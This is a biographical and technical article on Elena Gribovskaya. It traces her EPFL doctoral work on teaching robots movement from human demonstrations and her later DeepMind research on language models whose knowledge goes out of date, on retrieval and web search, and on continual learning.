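# Elena Gribovskaya: from robot learning at EPFL to language models at Google DeepMind

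## Who is Elena Gribovskaya, and what is documented about her career?

Elena Gribovskaya is a machine learning researcher. She wrote her doctoral thesis at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, on teaching robots coordinated movement from human examples, and presented it in 2012. Since 2021 the same name has appeared on papers about language models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Those papers cover models whose knowledge goes out of date and whether a model can combine two facts without writing out the steps. Her work left no public trace for about nine years between the thesis and the first DeepMind paper, and so far only the name connects the roboticist to the language model researcher.

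### The two fields

To make a robot arm fill a glass, an engineer ordinarily programs the movement, specifying where the hand goes, how fast, and what to do if the glass has moved. That takes an expert for every task, and people find it surprisingly hard to specify things they do without thinking. Learning from demonstration, also called programming by demonstration or imitation learning, replaces the program with examples. An abstract in EPFL's research directory defines it as transferring new skills to a machine by relying on demonstrations from a user. Someone performs the movement a few times, often by guiding the robot's arm by hand while sensors record the positions. An algorithm then fits a model to the recordings, and the robot moves according to the model.

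Teaching by demonstration could let people who are not engineers program robots, which would widen the range of jobs robots can do, according to another abstract from EPFL. But a few recordings cover only a few situations. A robot that simply replays one will miss the glass if it has been moved, so the model has to learn what the demonstrations have in common and apply it to positions nobody demonstrated.

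A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which can be a word or part of a word. The standard model in the *Mind the Gap* experiments (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) has a vocabulary of 50,259 pieces and 287 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, an algorithm goes through a very large collection of text in batches, adjusting the parameters slightly after each one so that the pieces that came next in the text get a higher probability.

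A language model learns facts as a by-product of predicting text, without anyone entering them. Text that begins "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" tends to continue with a particular name, and a network can only predict that name reliably if its parameters contain some information about Stevie Wonder's family. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) starts from earlier research showing that models store facts in their parameters and retrieve them to complete simple sentences of this kind. Because a model learns its facts from text, they are as old as that text unless someone updates the model or lets it look things up.

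### Voronezh and Lausanne

Most of what is known about Gribovskaya's early career comes from a four-page CV at the end of her thesis, *Imitation Learning of Motion Coordination in Robots* (2012). The CV lists her doctorate as "to be submitted" and gives a start date but no end date for her job at EPFL, so she apparently wrote it before submitting the thesis.

Gribovskaya studied at Voronezh State University in Russia, where she earned a BSc in applied mechanics in 2004 and an MSc in applied mathematics in 2006, both with honours. She wrote her master's thesis, in Russian, on fuzzy adaptive control of nonlinear systems. Control means computing the commands that keep a machine doing what one wants. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, and a fuzzy one uses graded conditions ("fairly close") instead of yes-or-no ones. She also names adaptive control as one of her tools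 in the abstract of her doctoral thesis, along with nonlinear dynamics and statistical learning.

In November 2006 she became a research assistant at EPFL's Learning Algorithms and Systems Laboratory (LASA), under the roboticist Aude Billard. A one-year EPFL scholarship, which by her account went to 10% of applicants, funded the start of her doctoral studies. She researched learning algorithms and developed software to control the robots. She also prepared deliverables for the European Commission, organised joint experiments with partner groups, and supervised master's students; she lists five student projects between 2007 and 2010. She worked on two European projects, Robot@CWE, on robots in collaborative working environments, and Feelix Growing, which took a developmental approach to robots that interact with people.

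She also spent time in other laboratories. In April 2008 she ran experiments that captured human motion with cameras at the Joint French-Japanese Robotics Laboratory of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, in Toulouse. In March and October 2009 she went to AIST, a Japanese national research institute in Tsukuba, for joint experiments with Abderrahmane Kheddar's group. Kheddar co-authored three of her papers from 2009 and 2011, all on robots that handle objects together with a person.

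The CV is one of the few public records in which Gribovskaya describes her own interests. She wanted to give robots advanced motor skills by having them learn from humans, and wrote of her theoretical interests, "I believe in machine learning and dynamical systems". (A dynamical system here is a rule that gives the velocity of a movement at every position.) She had presented work at a Women in Machine Learning workshop in 2009 and had worked on active learning, in which the learner influences which examples it gets next. Machine learning was already among her stated interests, but nothing in the CV concerns language.

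She also reviewed for *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* and *Autonomous Robots*, co-chaired a student activities committee of the IEEE's robotics society in 2008, and was local chair of the 2011 HRI Pioneers workshop for young researchers in human-robot interaction.

The thesis is EPFL's number 5112, and its title page is dated 24 February 2012. Billard supervised it. Hannes Bleuler presided over the jury, with Etienne Burdet, Max-Olivier Hongler and Sethu Vijayakumar as examiners. Two other EPFL records confirm where she did the doctorate. Billard's staff page, EPFL's *Aude Billard*, lists Gribovskaya (2012) among her past doctoral students, and the university's publication repository has an author record, EPFL's *Gribovskaya, Elena*, that gives LASA as her affiliation. That record includes the Voronezh master's thesis alongside the robotics papers, so the CV is not the only evidence linking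 Voronezh and Lausanne.

### Publications, and the move to language models

The fullest list of her papers is dblp's *Elena Gribovskaya*, an entry in a free bibliography of computer science. As of May 2025 it had eight robotics items from 2008 to 2011: one journal article and seven items from conferences, including a short piece on the HRI Pioneers workshop. Billard is a co-author of every one except the workshop piece. (The CV has an earlier conference paper, from 2007, which is missing from the database.)

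The entry lists nothing from 2012 to 2020. It resumes in 2021 with work on language models, and by the end of 2024 it has seven separate works, some listed twice because the database counts a preprint and its conference version as two items. A list on another bibliography site, CSauthors' *Elena Gribovskaya*, adds one publication in 2025 and has the same gap.

The DeepMind papers are more informative about her position there than any biography that has turned up. The earliest, *Mind the Gap*, lists her as "Lena Gribovskaya", Lena being the usual short form of Elena, and notes that she contributed equally with the first two authors, Angeliki Lazaridou and Adhiguna Kuncoro. It gives every author's affiliation as DeepMind, London. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud, Cai and colleagues, 2021), the December 2021 report on DeepMind's large language model Gopher, credits the fact-checking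 results to Gribovskaya, Domenic Donato and Lazaridou in its statement of contributions. Footnotes there mark people who had done the work as interns, who belonged to Google or Meta, or who had since left for another company, but her name has no such footnote.

She had a larger role in two 2022 papers. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test of how models handle new knowledge. She is one of its four equal contributors and one of its two corresponding authors, and a symbol next to her name and Tomáš Kočiský's appears to mark the project leads. She is also one of four equal contributors to *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022), a paper on connecting a language model to web search. She is the sixth of seven authors on a 2023 preprint on continual learning,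 the problem of training a model on new material without losing what it learned before.

Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team in 2023, and Gribovskaya's affiliation is Google DeepMind on the first paper with Sohee Yang, which appeared at the ACL conference in August 2024. The company also has a page, dated 26 November 2024, for the follow-up, *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), by Yang, Kassner, Gribovskaya and colleagues.

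The most recent Google document found that names her is the July 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber, Schaekermann et al., 2025). It lists her, without a role, among many hundreds of contributors, including Lazaridou. This suggests that she worked on Gemini in some capacity, but it doesn't show what she did or whether she was still at the company when the report came out.

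### What is missing

Searches for a profile page, a talk biography, a LinkedIn page and a record on OpenReview, a site many machine learning conferences use for reviewing and where authors often list past employers, turned up no first-hand source on the years after her thesis. She was at DeepMind by 2021, but when and how she joined is undocumented, as is what she did from 2012 to 2020. The empty years in her bibliography show only that no computer science papers appeared under her name. She could have worked in industry, changed fields or taken a break from work. Her position in 2026 is also unknown.

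The single dblp entry is weak evidence that the papers are all by one person, because bibliographic databases sort papers largely by author name and sometimes merge two people who share a name. The CSauthors list has the same weakness.

The records are largely consistent within each half of the career. The robotics papers agree with the thesis and the CV. In the language model papers, "Lena" and "Elena" share eight co-authors between *Mind the Gap* and *StreamingQA*, so they are very unlikely to be two different people at DeepMind, and the work e-mail addresses on the 2022 and 2024 papers have the same user name. But no co-author in the database entry appears on both the robotics and the language model papers. None of the language model papers includes a biography mentioning Lausanne, and Billard's list of former students gives names and years but no later employers.

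No source found so far contradicts the idea that the EPFL and DeepMind researchers are the same person. The name is not very common, and a roboticist who worked with statistical learning in 2011 could plausibly be working on language models ten years later. A short professional biography mentioning both EPFL and DeepMind would confirm the link, but none has been found.

### Public statements on AI

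General searches on her name found no talk, interview, post or signed statement by her on AI risk, safety or governance. The searches did not systematically cover the signatories of open letters, so she may have signed one. The two invited talks in her CV, from 2008 and 2010, were about robots. The closest she comes to a public position is a sentence in the 2022 paper on web search, where she, Lazaridou and two colleagues suggest that it might be good "to slow down the race towards the biggest model". They were giving advice about research priorities. They had found that a model with access to search results could answer questions better than a model of similar or larger size without it, and they wanted more attention to using models well. The Gopher report includes work on toxic language and social bias, but Rae and colleagues credit those analyses to other people in the statement of contributions.

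## How did her doctoral work teach robots to move from human examples?

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to store it as a timetable of where the hand should be at each moment, which a controller then makes the arm follow. If someone holds the arm back for a second, the timetable keeps running, and on release the arm cuts across to the point it should have reached by then, skipping the part of the path in between. The timetable also doesn't adjust if the target, such as a glass, has moved. Engineers can add rules for stretching or shifting the recorded path, but Gribovskaya argues that good rules depend heavily on the task and are hard to find for movements in several dimensions.

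Her thesis replaces the timetable with a dynamical system, a rule that gives a velocity for each position, with zero velocity at the target. The robot computes the velocity for its current position, moves for a fraction of a second, and computes again. After a push, it carries on from wherever it has ended up, because it has no timed path to fall behind.

The demonstrations have to supply the shape of the movement. An engineer could write a simple version of such a rule without them, telling the hand to move towards the target at a speed proportional to the distance. The hand would then travel in a straight line, but a robot putting a brick into a box has to lift the brick over the edge first.

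### Fitting the rule

The core of the thesis is a method that Gribovskaya published in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2011 with Billard and Mohammad Khansari-Zadeh, a fellow doctoral student. Gribovskaya credits Khansari-Zadeh with deriving the condition for stability near the target and with the experiments on one of the robots, the KATANA arm.

Every recorded instant of the demonstrations gives a pair of measurements, the hand's position relative to the target and its velocity. An algorithm then fits a Gaussian mixture to the pairs, which means describing them as a handful of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. It does this by expectation-maximization, alternating between two steps: estimating how far each cluster accounts for each data point, and adjusting the clusters to fit the points better. Position and velocity are correlated within a cluster, so each cluster yields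 a linear rule for predicting velocity from position. Gaussian mixture regression blends these local rules into one:

v = Σₖ hₖ(x) (Aₖx + bₖ)

Here x is the position of the hand, v is the velocity the robot should adopt, and k runs over the clusters. Aₖ is a matrix, the slope of the local rule: the covariance between velocity and position in cluster k, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance of position. The constant bₖ makes the rule pass through the centre of the cluster. The weight hₖ(x) depends on how near the hand is to the cluster:

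hₖ(x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Sₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Sⱼ)

N(x; μₖ, Sₖ) is the height at x of a bell curve with centre μₖ and covariance Sₖ, and πₖ is the cluster's prior weight, roughly its share of the data. The blending weights add up to one and change as the hand moves, so the blended rule can produce curved paths even though each local rule is linear.

Because the slope is a matrix, the velocity in one direction can depend on the position in another. A hand that lifts a brick over an edge passes the same height twice, once going up and once coming down, so both its height and its horizontal position are needed to determine its vertical velocity.

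An invented one-dimensional example, with the target at 0, shows the blending. Rule A is centred at 2 and gives v = −0.5x; rule B is centred at 0.5 and gives v = −2x. Both have variance 1 and the same prior weight. At x = 1.25, halfway between the centres, each rule gets a weight of 0.5. Rule A gives −0.625 and rule B gives −2.5, so the blended velocity is about −1.56, which moves the hand towards 0.

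Now someone pushes the hand back to x = 2. This is the centre of rule A and 1.5 away from the centre of rule B, so the weights become about 0.75 and 0.25. The rules give −1 and −4, and the blend is about −1.74, so the hand still heads for the target without replanning. If the target then jumps from 0 to 1, the robot subtracts the shift from its position and applies the same formula at x = 1, which gives about −1.39.

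### Will the arm stop in the right place?

In the invented example, the robot always reaches the target because both rules give zero velocity there and point towards it from everywhere else. Rules fitted to real data may not do this, because each bₖ comes from the recordings. Their blend can have zero velocity at an unintended point, called a spurious attractor, where the robot would stop short of its goal.

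Gribovskaya deals with the neighbourhood of the target mathematically. The algorithm fixes the centre of one cluster at the target, with zero velocity, and keeps it there during fitting. It also rotates some of the data recorded nearby to create artificial examples of approaching from other sides. Very close to the target only this cluster matters, so the rule reduces to v = Ax. If the symmetric part of A, (A + Aᵀ)/2, has only negative eigenvalues, the distance to the target shrinks at every instant, and a hand that starts close enough will settle there. (The argument treats the weights of the other clusters as zero, which is true only up to numerical precision.)

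Further out there is no such proof. The algorithm draws a box around the demonstrations, simulates movements from a grid of points on the edge of the box, and checks that they all reach the target. It starts with two clusters, and if any movement fails, it fits again with another cluster or more data. The check took at most about two minutes in her experiments. But a finite number of simulations can miss a bad starting point, and the method gives no guarantee outside the box. If someone pushes the robot out there, she suggests switching to a simple linear rule until it is back inside.

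She argues that a purely local guarantee is often enough. The shape of a curved movement usually comes from the object, so it makes little sense to reproduce it at the other end of the room, and a statistical model is unreliable far from its data. This is a good argument for not reproducing the shape everywhere, but the robot must still end up somewhere sensible after a hard push, so the method needs the fallback.

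In a separate 2011 paper, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard guaranteed convergence from any starting position with SEDS, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems. SEDS fits the same formula but, with the target at 0, requires every bₖ to be zero and the symmetric part of every Aₖ to have only negative eigenvalues. Half the squared distance to the target then changes at the rate Σₖ hₖ(x) xᵀAₖx. Every term in that sum is negative away from the target, whatever the weights are, so the hand always converges. SEDS gives up some accuracy in return. Since the distance can only shrink, it can't faithfully reproduce a demonstration in which the hand first backs away from the target.

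### Tests on equations and on robots

Gribovskaya began with five artificial systems whose equations she knew, four in two dimensions and one in three, so that she could compare the learned movement with the true one. Six training paths were enough for most of them. The fitted models needed between 2 and 13 clusters. On 20 test paths per system, the average position error was between 0.4% and 1% of the average path length. Adding noise to the training data raised this error to between 1% and 10%.

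The KATANA, a six-joint industrial-type arm, learned to put a wooden brick into a container. HOAP-3, a small humanoid with four joints in each arm, learned to grasp a box that fit its narrow grip only from the right direction. A person guided each arm through the task five times. The models needed only four and five clusters, but the average position errors were much larger than in the artificial tests, at 21% of the path length for the KATANA and 33% for HOAP-3. Part of this error is probably variation in the teaching, since human demonstrations differ from one another and provide no exact path to compare with. She reports that both robots reached their targets and completed the tasks from new starting positions, but gives no success rate. In another test, she moved the KATANA's target several times during the movement, and the arm still reached it.

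EPFL's *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, a short notice about the journal paper, lists three strengths of the method: generalising to new situations, replanning quickly after disturbances, and combining movements with different attractors, or resting points. The evidence for the third is the thinnest. It comes from the three-dimensional artificial system, where the method learned the movement around two attractors and sent the hand to one or the other depending on where it started.

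In a related experiment, Gribovskaya and Billard had the two robots learn the orientation of the hand as well as its position, from four demonstrations per task. One learned system controlled the hand's position and another its orientation, so the hand turned towards the right angle while still approaching, as people's hands do. With only four joints, HOAP-3 can't always achieve both exactly, so the controller gave more weight to whichever had varied less across the demonstrations.

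The third robot, the child-sized humanoid iCub, learned a ping-pong forehand that reached a ball and stopped there. Its motors prevented anyone from moving the arm by hand, so a teacher wore motion sensors and controlled the arm's seven joints remotely. Gribovskaya used this task to compare her method with dynamic movement primitives, the best-known alternative at the time, which Auke Ijspeert, Jun Nakanishi and Stefan Schaal had introduced. A movement primitive combines a spring-like pull, which is certain to bring the hand to the target, with a learned push that shapes the movement. The push depends on an internal clock and fades out as the clock runs down, leaving only the pull.

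The two methods responded differently to changes in the starting point or the target. When she started the hand in the middle of the demonstrated path, the movement primitive squeezed the whole demonstration into the remaining distance, while her method followed the rest of the path. When she moved the ball up after the iCub had started, the primitive's path swung widely and tended to overshoot. When the target moved closer, the primitive's motion was jerky and took longer to reach it.

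She made these comparisons by looking at plotted paths, without an error score for the two methods. She also ran the movement primitives without a rule for resetting the clock after a disturbance. She acknowledges that a good rule would avoid the bad responses, but objects that one is hard to design. Movement primitives had advantages too. They converged from any starting point, learned from a single demonstration, reproduced it more exactly when starting nearby, and had an extension for avoiding obstacles, which her method lacked.

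### Coordinating two arms

When someone holds a cup of tea in one hand and drops in a sugar cube with the other, the position of the hands relative to each other at the drop matters more than the path either hand takes. In work from 2008, the first presented in the thesis, Gribovskaya and Billard had the robot HOAP-3 learn these relations explicitly.

The algorithm aligns the demonstrations in time and finds periods when the relative position of the hands stays almost constant. The posture held in each period becomes a candidate, for instance both hands holding the sides of a cube. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences of states, then merges similar postures and drops any that rarely occur in the demonstrations, such as those caused by the teacher pausing accidentally. This reduced the candidates from five to three for lifting a cube onto a pedestal and from seven to four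 for moving a tray.

A simple linear dynamical system drives each hand, and the learned postures couple the two. While the robot holds a posture, the controller makes both hands move at the same velocity, so the distance between them can't change. It also adjusts the speed of both systems so that the hands arrive together at the learned time. When the experimenters moved the cube as the robot was reaching for it, both arms changed course and arrived at the same time. When they moved the pedestal while the robot was carrying the cube, the robot took the cube to the new place without dropping it.

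These results are limited in scope. The hands moved in nearly straight lines because this part of the work did not use the learned rules for curved motion. The objects were light, and a person had to specify which posture went with each object.

### Carrying a load with a person

The last part of the thesis tries to give a robot the ability to coordinate by feel, as two people largely do when they carry a table. It grew out of experiments in 2009 with Abderrahmane Kheddar, Paul Evrard, Sylvain Calinon and Billard on HRP-2, a full-sized Japanese humanoid. A teacher controlled the robot's arm through a device that passed on the forces at the robot's wrist, while a partner lifted the other end of a beam. Gribovskaya says she helped collect the data, ran simulations, prepared the task models and developed software for the tests on the robot.

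The robot then lifted the beam autonomously with several people. It often succeeded, but it did not adjust its speed properly when its partner moved faster than in the demonstrations. When a partner tried to stop suddenly, the robot kept moving up, and some participants felt it trying to accelerate upwards as they pushed down. The model used force as an input for choosing a velocity, but forces beyond those in the demonstrations had little influence, so the robot followed the path it had learned.

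Gribovskaya, Kheddar and Billard addressed this in a 2011 paper whose results all come from simulation. Two simulated arms lift a beam, one standing in for the human leader and the other learning to follow. Gribovskaya chose simulation partly because it is hard to hold a person's behaviour constant while measuring the robot's. The follower learned from 15 demonstrations at different speeds. Its rule has the same form as before, but it uses velocity and force instead of position and predicts how both will change from moment to moment. An unexpected force therefore shifts the follower to a different speed, and at zero force it comes to rest.

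A separate controller sets the arm's stiffness K, which is how strongly it resists when something pushes it off its plan. It extends a method that Gowrishankar Ganesh and colleagues had based on human muscle control, and changes the stiffness at each step by

ΔK = βₓ|eₘ| − β_f|e_f| − γK

The movement error eₘ makes the arm stiffer. It counts only errors opposite to the partner's force, because an error in the same direction probably means the robot is giving way, as it should. The force error e_f is the gap between the predicted force and the force the robot feels. It suggests that the partner has changed plan, so it makes the arm softer. The last term gradually relaxes the arm when nothing is wrong. The constants βₓ, β_f and γ set the strength of each effect, and β_f is larger than βₓ, so the arm softens faster than it stiffens.

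The follower kept up when the leader changed course mid-lift to go higher, stop lower, or bring the beam back down. With a standard controller that only resists motion, the leader had to push considerably harder and the beam stayed tilted. In another run, the follower began with a stiffness of 35 newtons per metre instead of the 10 used in the demonstrations. With the stiffness fixed there, it moved too fast and oscillated at the end, but the adaptive controller brought it to a smooth stop. The new controller clearly improved on the HRP-2 behaviour, but the leader was a program with a preset plan, and nobody had yet tried the controller with a person.

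### Limits

Gribovskaya acknowledges several limits of these methods. A rule that doesn't depend on time can't make the hand arrive at a particular moment, which tennis and catching require. In a 2010 conference paper on catching a moving object, Seungsu Kim, Gribovskaya and Billard explored speeding up and slowing down a learned movement. Each rule also ends at its target, so a task with several stages needs another mechanism to switch between rules. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of dimensions, and the learned rules don't account for the forces in the robot's joints when planning motion. For robots working with people, she could not prove that the combined system is stable without making assumptions about how the person behaves.

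Billard's laboratory still uses both ideas. EPFL's *Publications* lists 2025 papers on controlling concrete-spraying robots with dynamical systems and on using imitation to help plan two-handed manipulation. It also lists a 2025 debate that Billard co-authored, "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?"

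## What did her DeepMind papers find about models whose knowledge goes out of date?

A language model whose training text ends in mid-2019 has no information about COVID-19 and will keep naming that year's heads of government after they have been replaced. Retraining it from scratch on newer text fixes this for a while but is expensive, especially for larger models. Between 2021 and 2023 Gribovskaya co-wrote three papers on how quickly models go out of date and what to do about it, and a fourth on models that learn a series of tasks. According to dblp, Angeliki Lazaridou is a co-author of all four. The models in these papers are far weaker than those of 2026, so the scores below are out of date, but the comparisons between methods are probably of more lasting interest.

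### How fast a model ages

In 2021, researchers usually tested a language model by shuffling a collection of documents, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The test documents came from the same years as the training documents, so the results couldn't show how the model would do on the next year's news.

For *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou and colleagues trained two models with the same design on equal amounts of text. The stale model's text ended in September 2017, while the control model's included text from 2018 and 2019, except the test documents. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years. The team ran this comparison on a public news archive, a much larger news collection of their own, and abstracts of scientific papers.

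They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

On the public archive, the control model had a perplexity of 21.1 and the stale model 22.5, which is 6% worse. The gap was 8% for the scientific abstracts and 16% for the larger news collection. The size of the gap partly reflects how much of the control model's training text came from the test period, which was 35% in the larger news collection and 6% in the public archive. In all three collections, the gap widened as the test documents got further from September 2017. The pattern also held for other test years and for German news, where the stale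 model was 15% worse.

The overall gap was only 6% because most words in a news article are the same from one year to the next. The stale model's performance worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. The team also picked out 287 words that were common in the test documents but either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. They included "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England, and "Ardern", the surname of the politician who became New Zealand's prime minister in late 2017. The stale model's perplexity on the 287 words was about 110.

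That figure combines first and later mentions, which differed greatly. The first time one of these words appeared in a document, perplexity was about 695. The second time, it was only 76 if the first mention was still within the text the model could look back over, because the model could copy the word.

A larger model went out of date just as fast. A model with 448 million parameters predicted the text 5.5% better overall than one with 287 million, but its gap to the control model grew at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller control model predicted the text better than the larger model did. The increase in size was modest, and the experiment can't show what a thousandfold increase would do. Still, a model of any size can't learn about an event from training text that doesn't mention it.

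The team also checked whether staleness affects answers to questions. They wrote 438 questions about who held various government posts in 2019 and put them to models whose training text ended in different years. The earlier the text ended, the fewer questions the model got right. (The most recent model did slightly worse than the one before it. It mixed up the American and Russian presidents, whose names often appeared together in 2019.)

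### Updating the parameters

The obvious remedy is to keep training. In dynamic evaluation, the model first predicts a new document and gets its score, and then an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that document more likely:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is its loss on the document (the negative log-probability it gave to the words), and α is the step size. The updated model then processes the next document.

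Dynamic evaluation closed about a fifth of the gap to the control model on both news collections. It helped more with the new words, where perplexity fell by 40%, from 110 to 66. On the scientific abstracts, the updated model did better than the control model, though the comparison slightly favors the updated model because the control model got no updates. Adjusting only the 198,000 bias terms, constants that the network adds at each layer, worked almost as well on the news archive as adjusting everything. But dynamic evaluation made the model worse at predicting older text, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned before.

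Perplexity doesn't directly show which facts a model has gained or lost, so Liška and colleagues built StreamingQA, a set of dated questions. They started from about 11 million news articles published between 2007 and 2020. For each article they chose, they first set a date in 2020 when someone might plausibly ask about it. For "recent" questions, the article was at most 30 days old on that date, while for "past" questions it could come from any time since 2007.

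DeepMind's model Gopher then wrote questions from some of the articles, and people wrote questions from others. The team discarded machine-written questions that gave away their answer or whose answer wasn't in the top ten Google results. Three annotators had to agree that a question was factual and unambiguous. This left about 27,600 machine-written and 8,800 human-written questions for testing. One, dated 30 May 2020, is about the name of Donald Trump's plan to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine, Operation Warp Speed.

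The team compared three versions of a model that answers from its parameters alone. They trained the first on articles up to the end of 2019. For the second, they took the first and trained it further on each month of 2020 in turn. They trained the third from scratch on everything up to the end of 2020. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer.

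On recent machine-written questions, the stale model scored 0.18, the model updated monthly scored 0.23, and the fully retrained model scored 0.24. Monthly updates therefore gave most of the benefit of retraining, and each took 95% fewer training steps. The updated model forgot little, scoring 0.15 on past questions against the stale model's 0.16, a difference close to the margin of error. This is much more reassuring than the forgetting under dynamic evaluation, but it covers only one year of updates. The scores were also very low, so the models had little knowledge of the past to forget.

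### Letting the model look things up

*Mind the Gap* already hinted that an outdated model may not need new parameters. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models news articles from 2009 and questions that the articles answered. One model was trained on text up to the end of 2008 and the other on text up to the end of 2009, but they scored exactly the same.

Liška and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by adding a search step. A retriever, a separate network that matches questions to passages, picks passages from the news archive, and a language model reads them and writes the answer. One can update such a system by adding new articles to the archive, without any training. In their best system, the language model read 64 passages at once. The table gives F1 scores on the machine-written questions.

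| System | Recent questions | Past questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search, text to end of 2019 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| No search, monthly updates in 2020 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| No search, retrained from scratch | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Search with 2020 articles, old reader | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Search with 2020 articles, reader updated monthly | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Old reader, given the right article | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.77 | 0.78 |

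Search helped far more than any amount of updating. Some of the gain came from the reader, which was a different kind of network from the model without search. But when the team used the same network for both, searching the 2020 articles still raised the stale model's score on recent questions from 0.18 to 0.34. Search also made new facts available as soon as the articles containing them were added to the archive. When the archive stopped one quarter before the questions, the best system scored 0.34 with its old reader, and adding the missing quarter's articles raised this to 0.57. Performance on older facts hardly fell, since those facts stay in the archive.

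Updating the reader as well helped a little more, plausibly because the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The team found that the retriever did worse on questions about people and organisations that are often in the news, presumably because so many similar articles mention them. A language model learns those names best from its training text.

When the team gave the retriever the dates of questions and articles, the typical gap between the article it chose for a recent question and the right one fell from about three years to 41 days. But the system was poor at interpreting time expressions within a question. One version scored 0.47 on past questions that named a month and year, and 0.36 on those with phrases like "3 months ago". The team also did not settle how a system should handle contradictions between old and new articles, such as those about the number of seasons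 of a television series that is still running.

### From a news archive to the whole web

A retriever has to learn its job from examples, and someone has to maintain the archive. In their 2022 paper on web search, Lazaridou and colleagues did without both, using Google Search and a language model with no extra training. Their system works in four steps:

1. It sends the question to Google word for word and downloads the top 20 results.
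2. Web pages are too long for the model to read whole, at about 2,000 words on average. The system cuts them into paragraphs of six sentences and keeps the 50 that share the most words with the question, giving rare words more weight.
3. It shows the model 15 worked examples, each with a piece of evidence, a question and an answer, followed by one of the paragraphs and the new question. The model writes four answers for each paragraph, 200 in all.
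4. It ranks the 200 answers and returns the best one.

The last step turned out to matter a great deal. The simplest ranking takes the answer that the model gave the highest probability, but this got worse once there were many paragraphs to choose from. The team suspected that the model gives a high probability to phrases that appear in the paragraph, whether or not they answer the question. Bayes' rule offers another way to judge an answer a to a question q, given the evidence e:

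p(a | q, e) = p(q | a, e) p(a | e) / p(q | e)

The first term on the right is the probability of the question given the answer and the paragraph. If a paragraph mentions a city only in passing, the question is hard to predict from the city and the paragraph. The best ranking combined several of these probabilities, using weights the team set on a tenth of the data.

The team tried this with Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. For a fair comparison, they also let the model without search write 200 answers and pick the most probable. On Natural Questions, which consists of simple factual questions, the share of exactly right answers rose from 25.8% to 32.7% with search and the simple ranking, and to 38.4% with the best ranking. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, the share rose from 21.2% to 30.3%. Accuracy in checking factual claims rose from 44.5%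 to 57.2%. The smallest gain, from 61.0% to 66.2%, was on StrategyQA, a set of odd yes-or-no questions such as whether a sloth could watch a whole episode of *Scrubs* underwater.

When the model used only one paragraph and gave one answer, search raised the Natural Questions score by just 1.4 points, so much of the improvement came from trying many paragraphs and choosing well among the answers. The right answer was in the 50 paragraphs for 85% of the questions, but the system returned it less than half the time.

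Search could also make up for size. A model with 7 billion parameters and search beat Gopher without search on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and on Natural Questions it needed only five paragraphs to do so. Even a model with 1 billion parameters managed it there. The smaller models also used less computation per question, although this count presumably leaves out the work done by Google's own computers. On claim checking and StrategyQA, search did little for models below 7 billion parameters, which were close to guessing with or without it. Finding the facts doesn't help much if the model can't reason about them. (How models join facts that they have stored is the subject of the next section.)

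The most direct test of outdated knowledge was small. Gopher's training text ended in November 2020, and the team found 80 questions about facts from 2021 or later. Search raised the score on these from 15.8% to 22.4%, a difference of about five questions. This was still lower than the 28.1% the system scored on the full set. The team's explanation is that outdated facts in the model's parameters conflict with the new ones on the pages search finds. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

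### Learning one task after another

Models also need updating when people want them to do something new. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training a general model further on examples of the new task. Someone who has already fine-tuned a model for several tasks can start again from the original or from one of the fine-tuned versions. In *Towards Robust and Efficient Continual Language Learning*, Fisch, Rannen-Triki and colleagues (2023) studied which starting point works better. They considered only how fast the model learns the new task, not what it forgets, since one can keep a copy of every earlier version.

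They fine-tuned a small model on one task and then on another, for 1,757 pairs of tasks. For many pairs the first task made no real difference, but some first tasks helped a lot and others did harm. Training first on judging sentence similarity clearly helped with 73% of the tasks that followed, while training first on mathematics problems clearly slowed the model down on 70%. The team couldn't explain why.

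Their method predicts which earlier version of the model will help with a new task. For each saved version, it uses a set of decision trees to estimate the chance of helping from simple features, such as whether the old and new tasks are of the same type, how well the old version already does on the new task, and whether the two tasks push the parameters in similar directions. The method starts from the version most likely to help if its predicted chance of helping is above 50%. Otherwise it starts from the original model.

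They tested it on sequences of three tasks. A method's score is the percentage of the possible improvement over ordinary fine-tuning that it achieves, with 0 meaning no improvement. When both earlier tasks were harmful, always continuing from the latest version scored −24.7, while the selective method detected this and scored 0. When a helpful task was followed by a harmful one, always continuing scored −2.4 and selecting scored 11.8. Selecting made no difference when both tasks were helpful, and it did slightly worse than always continuing when a neutral task came before a helpful one (15.0 against 19.8). So the method mainly protects against bad starting points. Fisch and colleagues used only one small model and at most two earlier tasks, and they warn that the system will pick a bad version more often when it has more saved versions to choose from.

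### Gribovskaya's part in this work

She shares equal credit with other lead authors on the three papers about outdated knowledge, so it is hard to separate her ideas from theirs. Fisch did the 2023 work as an intern at Google DeepMind, and no statement of contributions lists what the others did.

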